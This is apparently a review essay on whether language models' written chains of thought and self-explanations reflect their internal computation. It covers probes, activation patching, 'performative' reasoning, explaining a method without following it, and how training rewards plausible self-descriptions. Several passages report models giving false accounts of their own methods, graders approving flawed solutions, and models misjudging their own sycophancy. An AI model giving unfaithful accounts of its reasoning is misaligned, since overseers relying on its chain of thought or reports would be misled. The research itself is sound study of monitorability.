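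The review also describes written steps that seem to have no effect on the answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model may calculate the third side as 16 cm, then add the correct length of 13 cm without noting the change, and answer 30 cm. The written steps would give 33 cm. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a chain of thought as an explanation until they have tested it causally, for example by activation patching. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model.

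### Reading the answer before the text gives it

Tracing a few chains can't show how often written steps matter. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used several hundred multiple-choice questions to measure how early a model settles on its answer. They tested two open models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science and often several steps of inference.

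The researchers cut each chain off at many different points and tried to predict the option the model would eventually choose. They did this in three ways:

- A probe read the model's activations up to that point. It had to combine activations from many tokens, because simple probes on single tokens did little better than chance.
- In forced answering, the researchers told the model to choose an option immediately.
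- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and named the option it had settled on, or replied "N/A" if there was none.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the chain, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues put a number on this by calculating how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the chain and taking the difference between the slopes:

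| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These values compare how quickly the probe's and the monitor's predictions improve with further text, not how accurate they are. A value near 0 means that both improve at about the same rate. A large value means that the monitor is still improving quickly while the probe, which was already accurate, improves little.

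If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, their slopes would be equal and the measure would be 0, even though the activations revealed more than the text. Something besides difficulty also affects the measure, since GPT-OSS scored 0.227 and R1 scored 0.012 on the same hard questions.

Boppana and colleagues call a chain *performative* when the model writes as though it were undecided but is already confident internally. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual choice a probability of over 90 percent before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

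A weaker model can need to write more to answer the same questions. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on smaller models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the smallest one, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

They also looked at moments when the text changes direction, such as backtracking, reconsidering or a sudden realisation. If models wrote these for show, they should be just as common when the model is confident throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish. Changes of direction made up 2.0 percent of the steps in these responses and 4.5 percent in the others. For backtracking alone, the figures were 0.1 and 0.3 percent. This suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty, but the claim in the paper's abstract that they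 occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong.

The timing is less clear. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, which would fit the model changing its answer internally and then writing about the change. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the text changed direction before the probe's prediction did, and the results changed considerably when the researchers used a different window or threshold.

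### What an early answer leaves open

An early prediction can't establish that what R1 wrote about the New World Order had no effect on its answer, partly because the prediction can change. Another MMLU question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 turned to the differences between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. The step that decided the answer therefore came after the probe had become confident in the wrong one.

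Cases like this seem to be uncommon on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, it used 68 percent fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of its accuracy. Most of the text after that point was therefore unnecessary for answering correctly.

Unnecessary steps can still affect the answer. A correct early prediction shows that the model could have answered without the rest of the chain, but the full chain was in the input when the model produced its answer. The model may have used that text to reach the same option in a second way. Similarly, someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 might still add up seven eights on paper, and a slip in the addition could change their answer.

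A probe may also find information that the model never uses, as Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, show with a small transformer that goes through six "latent" steps before it answers. These steps are vectors and produce no text. From three inputs, the model has to compute

s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂ · x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and s₃ is 66 − 50 = 16.

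The researchers could read the intermediate value s₂ from the activations at all six latent steps. They then gave the model a wrong x₂ and restored the correct activations at one step at a time. This corrected about 80 percent of the answers at the first step, around 70 percent at the second, and none at the later ones. That doesn't mean all the later steps were unused, because the model still answered most problems correctly when it could read only the third or only the fourth. Neither test showed that the model used the fifth or sixth step, so the answer didn't seem to depend on s₂ there.

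To find out whether an answer depends on a written step, then, researchers have to change the step.

### Replacing a step while leaving the text alone

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses a task in which every change to a step implies one particular new answer. The prompt gives facts about invented names, so the model can't know the answer from training. The model has to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down each result.

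A simple item in this format could contain these facts:

- The friend of Dalvo is Grunkum.
- The teacher of Grunkum is Velmit.
- The teacher of Toraz is Pendow.

The model is asked who teaches Dalvo's friend. It writes "Step 1: Grunkum", "Step 2: Velmit" and "Answer: Velmit". The fact about Toraz is not used yet.

The researchers next run a second prompt, in which the friend of Dalvo is Toraz. Here the model writes "Step 1: Toraz", and they save the activations at that name. They return to the original prompt and let the text run as far as "Step 1: Grunkum", but at one layer they replace the activations at "Grunkum" with those saved from "Toraz". The text still reads "Grunkum". From there the model continues by itself:

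| Final answer | Verdict on step 1 |
|---|---|
| Pendow | load-bearing |
| Velmit | no effect |
| any other name | disrupted |

As with the swap of Texas for California, the requirement of a particular new answer makes this a strict test.

In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 of 36 produced the predicted answer for 76.9 percent of the steps. Putting the same activations at a random position outside the step did so in 11.3 percent of cases, and patching after the model had answered never did. To set an upper limit on what the method could detect, the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write the whole chain again, which produced the predicted answer 83 percent of the time. The 76.9 percent result is about 93 percent of that limit (the paper gives 96).

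By layer 20, changing the name no longer had any effect, presumably because later tokens had already read it from the earlier layers.

Text editing is a more common test. The experimenter changes "Grunkum" to "Toraz" in the written step, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. On the same items, this produced the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time. Of the steps that passed only one of the two tests, 111 passed text editing and 14 passed activation patching. The gap between the tests' success rates was largest for the easiest items, at 20.2 percentage points with two facts, compared with 6.6 points with six.

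Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their steps. But patching may understate it, because a patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers unchanged and information about "Grunkum" can still reach later tokens from there, whereas an edit changes the name at every layer. The researchers acknowledge that the model receives different information in the two tests. The true proportion could lie between 76.9 and 88.2 percent.

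The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. At its best middle layer, 54.8 percent passed, falling from 68.4 percent for two-step chains to 29.7 percent for six-step chains. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75 and 79 percent at every length. Part of the smaller model's drop could come from the last step, where a model only has to copy a name into the answer line to pass. That step is half of a two-step chain but a sixth of a six-step chain. Only 120 of the 250 items were usable for the smaller model, because the researchers excluded chains with a wrong answer or the wrong format.

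### Editing the steps as text

Because the names are invented, the model almost has to work through the facts. Text edits on more realistic tasks give more varied results. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four tasks in which the written steps determine the answer exactly. In one, the model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false criteria, each worth a set number of points, and then gives the total. In another, it follows a short computer program line by line, writes down each variable's value and then gives the output. In the other two, it checks claims against sub-questions or against a table.

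The researchers first checked whether a model's answer agreed with its own steps. They then edited the steps, for example by changing a criterion from true to false, and checked whether the new answer agreed with the edited version. These are the results for two of the larger models:

| Task | Qwen3-235B, own steps | Qwen3-235B, edited steps | Llama 3.1 70B, own steps | Llama 3.1 70B, edited steps |
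|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry marking | 83% | 83% | 70% | 77% |
| Checking claims | 45% | 12% | 81% | 74% |
| Checking tables | 66% | 77% | 47% | 64% |
| Following a program | 74% | 17% | 60% | 47% |

Qwen3-235B followed an edited marking scheme as reliably as its own, but usually ignored an edited program trace. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong models can work out what a program does directly from the code, without the trace. To mark a chemistry answer, a model still has to add up the criteria. When the researchers let models pass the steps to an external tool that calculated the result, most of the inconsistency across the tasks disappeared, so some of the original failures were probably mistakes in the final calculation.

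A model may have relied on a step in its original trace even if it ignores an edit to that step. The program is still in the prompt, so the model might detect that the edited trace contradicts it and start again, which would make it robust to false steps.

### Moving activations between runs

Other researchers compare a run in which the model writes its steps with one in which it doesn't. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, take the activations at the written steps, replace them with activations from a run without steps, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. They do the same at randomly chosen tokens outside the steps and combine the two falls in an index for each layer:

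index = (fall from the steps − fall from other tokens) / (fall from the steps + fall from other tokens)

They calculate the falls on a logarithmic scale and set negative values of the index to 0. If patching the steps caused a fall of 0.6 and patching other tokens caused a fall of 0.2, the index would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If both caused a fall of 0.6, it would be 0.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several pieces of general knowledge, Qwen3-4B had an average index of 0.0000, although 76.9 percent of its steps passed the test with invented names. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a model may be able to answer StrategyQA questions from memory, which it can't do for questions about invented people. The index also averages over all layers, most of which may have no effect, and it counts as 0 whenever other tokens matter as much as the steps.

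A low index doesn't prove that the model bypassed its steps, either. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that attention may copy a step's content to other tokens in an early layer. Patching the step in a later layer would then have no effect, even though the answer depends on the step's content. This is probably why the effect disappeared by layer 20 in the test with invented names.

The index also varied with the task. It was almost always near 0 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and tended to be higher on school maths problems that needed longer calculations. On StrategyQA, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained specifically for reasoning, scored 0.0820, while the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. Small differences between models deserve little weight, because the published heatmaps cover only 20 questions per model and the results table gives two unrelated models,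 phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, identical figures in every column.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched activations from single tokens in a chain of thought into a run where they had told the model to give only the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 percent with written steps and 8.7 percent without. At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5 percent of the problems, including nearly all of those the model had got wrong with written steps.

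This result does not establish that the answer was already in the activations and that the writing added nothing. The researchers tried patches from every token at about half the layers, or nearly 3,000 attempts for a chain of typical length, and only 18 to 33 percent of the attempts succeeded, depending on the layer. Random vectors of the same size also worked in 20.7 percent of the places where a real patch had worked.

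After a patch, the model was right 62.5 percent of the time when the patch led it to write out full reasoning despite the instruction, compared with 10.8 percent when it wrote only a number. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked best, but only if the model then had room to write. They seem mostly to have prepared the model to start solving the problem, and it still had to write out the solution.

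In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) looked for a way to get correct answers with less written reasoning. For each question, they averaged the activations that had led to the correct answer when patched in, subtracted half the average of those that had failed, and turned the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. Across 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for a full chain of thought. The model wrote 19 tokens per question, about a tenth of the usual length.

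The model can therefore reach the answer without a long chain. But to find the direction, the researchers first had to generate the chain and use the correct answer to sort the activations, so the comparison with 69 percent isn't fair. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement. On questions that required calculation, the model still wrote short intermediate steps.

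Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for the attention heads involved in chain-of-thought reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B 32 word problems from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic questions, and copied the outputs of heads from runs with written steps into runs without them. Copying one head's output at a time had little effect, but copying the outputs of a selected group made the model's predictions much more like those it makes after writing steps. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it.

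On 32 problems, removing one selected group of attention heads throughout the chain of thought reduced the number of correct answers from 21 to 0, while removing random heads reduced it to 12. But removing a control group of heads, which the researchers had chosen by their response to random activations, reduced it to 4, so some of the damage may come from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

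The selected heads aren't specific to written reasoning. Without them, accuracy on bare equations fell from 34.38 to 9.38 percent, and in some failures the model confused the problem with the worked example in its prompt. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as support for reasoning in general. Because they removed the heads both while the model wrote the steps and while it answered, the experiment can't show whether the answer depended on the content of the steps.

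### Tasks that need the steps

Many of these differences make sense if models rely on written steps mainly when they can't reach the answer without them. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that, besides the large gain on GSM8K, a chain of thought raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from less than 1 to 66 percent. It made little difference on questions about sport, where accuracy was 74 percent without steps and 79 percent with them, and it lowered accuracy on film recommendations from 63 to 53 percent.

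A large gain shows that writing the chain helps, but not that the content of each step contributes to the answer. Some of the gain could come from the additional forward passes, regardless of the words. Dura and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra tokens let a model do hidden calculations. The test with invented names is better evidence that content matters, because changing one name in a step usually changed the answer to the one that followed from the new name.

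Whether a stronger model relies more or less on its written steps depends on the task. It needs them less when it already knows the answer or can work it out in one pass, as R1 often can on MMLU. When it can do neither, it may be better than a weak model at using what it has written. This would explain why Qwen3-4B depended on its steps more than Qwen3-1.7B did. The smaller model still answered the counted items correctly, perhaps because it looked facts up in the prompt again instead of relying on its own text. This explanation is only a plausible guess, since it rests on two models from one family.

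The claim that written steps do not produce the answer is therefore true of some steps in some tasks. It is probably true of much of what R1 wrote about the New World Order, and it is true of a miscalculated 16 that the model replaces with 13 without noting the change. It is false of most of the steps Qwen3-4B wrote about invented names, and it poorly describes how Llama 3.1 8B solves school maths problems.

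## Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but described its method incorrectly. Researchers had to trace the model's circuits to discover this error. A model can also describe a procedure correctly and then fail to follow it, which anyone who knows the right answer can notice.

### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude chose 9.11. Its stated reason was that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which supports the opposite answer. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the difference is −0.79. GPT-4o chose 9.11 too and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. But when asked how to compare decimals, both models correctly explained how to align the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude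 used the same two numbers as an example and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

Zhang calls this *computational split-brain syndrome*, by analogy with neurological conditions in which brain systems fail to coordinate. On this view, models explain procedures through one pathway and carry them out through another, and nothing automatically connects the two. Zhang attributes the problem to how language models are designed and trained, and expects it to persist at any scale.

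The example may instead show that writing 9.90 in place of 9.9 made the comparison easier, as a chain of thought often does. Claude compared the numbers correctly while explaining the method, so it was able to follow the procedure. Zhang also presents these replies as illustrations and doesn't say how often the models gave them.

### Representation and exact computation

Zhang supports the diagnosis with claims about representation, computation and training. On representation, Zhang claims that a model's representation of "9.11" has to be a compromise between its uses as a date, a version number and a quantity. LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older open model from Meta, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". This shows that the model associates 9.11 with the attacks of 11 September. It doesn't show that the association causes the wrong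 comparison, because neither prompt involves arithmetic. Researchers could test this by suppressing the date features while the model compares the two numbers.

Zhang also found that distances between the model's vectors for numbers don't follow numerical order. For example, "10" is closer to "1" than to "9". But a model can represent numbers usefully without keeping them in order, as the repeating patterns in GPT-J's helix show.

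The claim about computation is that transformers can't perform exact operations. Zhang argues that attention only averages information already present, so the MLPs have to produce the result. The MLPs in question are piecewise linear, which means that they divide the possible inputs into regions and compute something of the form ax + by + c in each. Zhang compares this with multiplication by taking the derivative with respect to x and then y:

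for xy, the result is 1 everywhere

for ax + by + c, the result is 0

Such a network therefore can't equal xy for all numbers, and Zhang concludes that training makes it memorise individual results.

The proof concerns multiplication over an unlimited range. It doesn't apply to addition, because x + y is already linear, or to the comparison of 9.9 and 9.11, which only requires the sign of x − y. A model also doesn't need an exact output to choose the right token. An internal estimate of 94.8 is good enough if it makes 95 the most likely answer. Zhang accepts that MLPs can approximate multiplication within a limited range, so the proof can't show what they learn in training within that range.

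Zhang also argues from complexity theory. Transformers of fixed depth can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, and Zhang mistakenly places multiplication outside it on the grounds that carries have to be passed along one after another. Multiplication of whole numbers is a standard example of a problem in TC⁰, since circuits of fixed depth can handle the carries in parallel.

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic, some of which have carry circuits, can add almost perfectly, so the architecture doesn't prevent accurate addition. Zhang responds to a similar case, a small model trained only on school maths, by arguing that such orderly circuits break down once the training data includes varied text. If so, the problem would lie in training rather than architecture, but Zhang reports no experiment showing that the circuits break down. Haiku was also trained on varied text, yet it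 added reliably and reused its lookup features in quite different contexts.

### What the t-SNE plot can show

The claim about training is that predicting the next token teaches a model to continue explanations and to continue calculations, without requiring the two to agree. To look for separate pathways, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms:

- an instruction, such as "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts…"
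- a finished calculation, such as "56 × 76 = 4256"
- a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days, 4256 in total

Zhang used LLaMA2-7B-chat to turn each text into a vector, then plotted the vectors with *t-SNE*, which draws vectors with thousands of numbers as dots on a plane. The instructions formed clusters away from the other two forms.

Such plots can mislead because of what t-SNE tries to preserve. For every pair of points, it calculates a similarity p from the original vectors and a similarity q from the positions on the plane. It then moves the dots to make this total as small as possible:

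sum over all pairs of p × log(p / q)

If two vectors are close, p is large, and drawing their dots far apart adds a lot to the total. If the vectors are far apart, p is tiny, and the total depends much less on the exact distance between their dots. The plot therefore preserves near neighbours fairly well, but the gaps between clusters mean little. The method also adjusts its scale to how crowded each neighbourhood is, so cluster sizes are unreliable. The user has to choose roughly how many neighbours count for each point, and a poor choice can split one cloud into several clusters or make random data look clustered.

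Zhang acknowledges that t-SNE may miss relevant structure. The paper also compares the average vector of each group directly, which avoids the distortions of the plot, and the instructions are again further from the other two forms than those two are from each other. The separation is therefore probably real, but it doesn't show that the model explains and calculates through different pathways. The texts differ in wording and purpose, and recipes would probably separate from restaurant reviews in the same way. The calculations also included their answers, so the model was reading them rather than working them out. Even if the groups differ along many directions, they could share the few that matter for multiplication.

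### Following written instructions

A better test is whether correct instructions improve a model's calculations. Zhang had three models multiply numbers without tools, first directly and then with correct step-by-step instructions:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit numbers, direct | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5-digit numbers, with instructions | 100% | 95% | 5% |
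| 10-digit numbers, direct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10-digit numbers, with instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude and Gemini could also write accurate instructions for 10-digit numbers, so the last row shows a large gap between explaining and executing. But both models followed the instructions almost perfectly for 5-digit numbers, which is evidence that the two abilities aren't completely separate. Zhang treats written steps as a workaround for what models can't do internally. That leaves the narrower claim that being able to explain a method doesn't help a model much until the method is written out.

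On 10-digit numbers, Claude and Gemini got at least 95 percent of the intermediate steps right and usually failed in the final addition. Small errors accumulate in a long calculation. If it takes 200 operations and each is correct 98 percent of the time, the whole calculation succeeds with probability

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

A person who understands long multiplication could fail for the same reason.

### Circuits for calculating and for naming a step

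Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, come closer to testing whether explaining and executing share circuits. They gave five open models tasks that use similar expressions but ask for different things:

| Task | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate | The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is | 5 |
| Spell out | The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is | two times one plus three |
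| Name the first step | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is | 2 * 5 |

For each task, the researchers estimated how much every connection between the model's components contributes to the answer, and took the top 2.5 percent as the circuit. They then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They ran the model on a prompt but replaced the activity on all connections outside the circuit with activity from an altered prompt that has a different answer. The result is the share of the model's normal performance that survives:

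share = (score with the circuit − score on the altered prompt) / (score on the original prompt − score on the altered prompt)

If the model scores 10 on the original prompt, 0 on the altered one and 3 with the borrowed circuit, the share is 0.3.

The circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words were similar, while those for calculating and spelling out the same expressions differed more, so the circuit depended more on the task than on the input. The circuits for calculating and for naming the first step could not fully perform each other's task, yet Qwen3-8B named the first step correctly every time and got 90.8 percent of the calculations right. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may calculate several terms at once instead of working out which comes first. If so, a model can correctly name the first step without following the order of operations when it calculates.

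The evidence for this is limited. The researchers mostly measured only the first token of each answer, and naming one term is much simpler than explaining a method. They also point out that a few shared connections could matter a lot even when two circuits overlap little. Low overlap is also common between tasks that seem closely related. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found little overlap among circuits for different tasks of grammar and word use. A study of explanation would therefore need to show that the circuits for explaining and executing a procedure overlap less than those for two comparable tasks.

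*The Validation Gap* (2025) identifies a mechanism for a related gap, between doing arithmetic and noticing errors in it. The models tested always predicted the correct results of simple sums but often missed errors in them. The circuits for checking were in the middle layers and those for calculating were mostly in later ones, so the models checked a sum before they had fully represented the correct result. Connecting the two stages significantly improved error detection. Because this intervention changed what the models could do, it is better evidence of a separation than a plot of vectors. However, the study concerns checking sums, not explaining how to do them.

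*Beyond Language* (2026) compares the same reasoning written as prose, mathematical notation and code. Moving activations from prose into maths preserved 65 to 73 percent of the model's top predictions, while moving them from prose into code preserved 16 to 22 percent. The paper attributes this gap to a difference between stating facts and specifying procedures. But code is still a written description of a procedure, and its unusual vocabulary could explain much of the gap.

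### Defining a concept and using it

The gap between explaining and doing also appears outside arithmetic. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the term *potemkin understanding*, named after the façades of Potemkin villages.

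Their definition starts from how exams work. An interpretation f of a concept labels each example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a small set of questions, S, that people answer correctly only if they have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

A model can pass a test that would convince an examiner it understands a concept, and still get other cases wrong. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which may not be true of models.

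Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then measured the potemkin rate, which is how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly. The rate averaged 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them. Because the classification rate is doubled so that guessing scores 1, a rate of 0.55 means that about 27 or 28 percent of the answers were wrong.

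In another test, models judged examples they had produced themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, which gives a disagreement score of 0.64 because the score is again doubled. The score was only 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. The researchers also built an automated test in which models write, answer and grade new questions, and they present its average rate of 0.62 as a lower bound. This is debatable, because a model that understands a concept may still make a mistake in grading.

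The study's main weakness is its comparison with people, who did not take the same test. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. Adding some classification questions to the keystone improved later performance only modestly, which makes the result more convincing. Still, the study measures behaviour and doesn't show what inside a model separates defining a concept from using it.

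Comparing overall rates can also hide failures. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a study of a market game, reports that under one type of prompt GPT-5-mini stated the right principle in 25.9 percent of cases and acted correctly in the same percentage. The text concludes that the gap between stating and acting had closed, but the table gives a gap of 14.8 percent. That gap is possible if the model stated the principle in some cases where it did not act correctly, and acted correctly in some where it did not state it. Researchers therefore have to compare explanations and actions case by case.

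### Solving a problem and judging a solution

More recent models show the opposite gap. They do a task well but are worse at judging a written account of how to do it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models on maths solutions with valid answers but flawed reasoning, which they made by removing a premise or a step, shuffling the steps, or replacing the argument with a circular one. All nine models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. When they graded the flawed solutions, o1 noticed that something was wrong in 25.2 percent of cases, GPT 5 in 51.6 percent and Claude Fable 5, the best, in 83.4 percent.

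People solved 80.8 percent of their problems and detected 74.5 percent of the flawed solutions. They worked only on easier problems, so the comparison with the models isn't exact. They were also close to chance when a step was missing, though a reasonable teacher might give full marks for a correct solution that skips a step.

The models often seemed to solve the problem themselves and then approve the solution because its answer matched theirs. One solution used invented laws, such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", to justify its answer of 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with a valid equation that the student had not written.

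Sun and colleagues tested whether the answer influenced the verdict. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and replaced the activations at the answer with those for a number one higher. This changed the verdict in 52 to 86 percent of cases. The answer clearly matters, but the result doesn't show that the models then detected the flawed reasoning, because the replacement gave them a wrong answer, which would itself be a good reason to reject the solution.

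These results also bear on Zhang's claim about scale, which rests partly on the scores of OpenAI's o3: 87.5 percent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but under 3 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. One model's low score can't show that later models will fail. On the grading task, newer models did much better than o1, and Sun and colleagues note that frontier models can now solve open problems in research mathematics. The models differ in training as well as size, so the improvement doesn't show that scale alone helps, and the best model still missed about a sixth of the flawed solutions. But the improvement does make a permanent limit on principled reasoning much harder to defend.

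### What a textbook explanation is evidence of

If a model can know a method without using it, its ability to explain the method says little about how it reached an answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model carried the 1, and the model says that it did. The description should change the odds as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(says it carried | it carried) / P(says it carried | it did not carry)

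A model that has learned the textbook explanation well may give it regardless of what its circuits do. The probability that it gives this explanation is then close to 1 whether or not it uses the textbook method, so the explanation barely changes the odds that it does. A correct answer doesn't help identify the method either, because a model can reach it another way, as Haiku did.

If a model relies only on its knowledge of the textbook method, it should describe the same method whether a user asks "How do you add two-digit numbers?" or "How did you get that?" Its description should also stay the same when researchers change how it adds. They could test this by weakening one of Haiku's pathways without changing its answer of 95, so that the conversation contained no clue to the change, and then asking how it found the sum.

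## How models learn to describe what they do

Lindsey and colleagues attribute Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 to differences in how it learned the two skills. Haiku learned to explain by simulating the explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. It could therefore learn a method of adding and a description that doesn't fit that method. The researchers didn't test their explanation, but others can check its consequences.

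### What training rewards

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, much of it written by people. Its penalty, or loss, for each token is

loss = −log p(actual next token | the text before it)

and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. When the text says "36 + 59 = 95", the loss is lower if the model gives 95 a higher probability. A circuit that carries the 1 and a pair of pathways like Haiku's have the same loss if they make 95 equally likely.

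The training text also includes explanations of sums by people such as teachers and pupils who have to show their working. After a question like "How did you get that?", the next words are often something like "I added the ones and carried the 1." Those words describe what a person did, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts them.

Suppose that 90 percent of the explanations of addition in a model's training text mention carrying and 10 percent mention estimating. The model's average loss at the word that names the method is lowest, at about 0.33, if it gives carrying a probability of 0.9 and estimating a probability of 0.1. If the model adds by estimating and gives "estimated" a probability of 0.9, its average loss rises to about 2.08. Training on this text therefore favors the typical explanation even when it is false of the model.

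A model still uses the same weights to explain and to calculate, and the two tasks can share representations when that helps predict the text. This may be why Haiku's rationale about preeclampsia matches its computation, but a match can arise this way only where the computation resembles what people write.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the usual objectives score each reply on its own. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of sample replies, using much the same loss as before. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training favours those with a high

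reward(prompt, reply)

The reward for a reply doesn't depend on the circuits that produced it, so if Haiku writes that it carried the 1, it gets the same reward whether or not it did.

Human raters, whose preferences often determine the reward, can't see the circuits either. They can check that 6 + 9 is 15 and that 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, and will find no mistake in Haiku's explanation. If Haiku instead wrote that it had estimated the total at about 92 and separately found that the last digit was 5, they couldn't tell whether this was true, and might find it odd. If they did, post-training would favour the textbook version. Researchers could test this guess about raters by showing them true and false explanations of sums for which the model's circuits are known.

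Pres and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences made models more likely to agree with users' beliefs, even incorrect ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' self-explanations, gives this tendency as one reason to doubt that these explanations reflect genuine introspection.

Some self-descriptions may also be part of the assistant role that post-training creates. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examines what models write about their own consciousness. When the researchers removed the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, the trained models largely answered as they had before post-training. Claims about consciousness are quite different from explanations of sums, but researchers could also ask a model, with and without that formatting, how it did a sum.

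### What the account predicts

If models learn their descriptions this way, they should describe the methods that people write about. They should give the same description when their mechanism changes but their answer doesn't. Because large models learn from similar text, one model's self-description should also fit other models about as well as it fits the model that wrote it.

Haiku's explanation of addition fits the first prediction, but so would an accurate explanation from a model that did carry the 1. Testing the second prediction would be more informative, but it requires control over the mechanism. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested something close to the third prediction, using models' behaviour rather than their circuits.

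They measured 12 model versions from six companies on nine evaluations, and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 0 means that the predictions didn't track the differences between subjects at all. These are the averages across all the evaluations:

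| Information given to the model | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. The correlation of 0.04 is partly due to models denying that they would give in to users. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject, and the researchers counted constant predictions as a correlation of zero.

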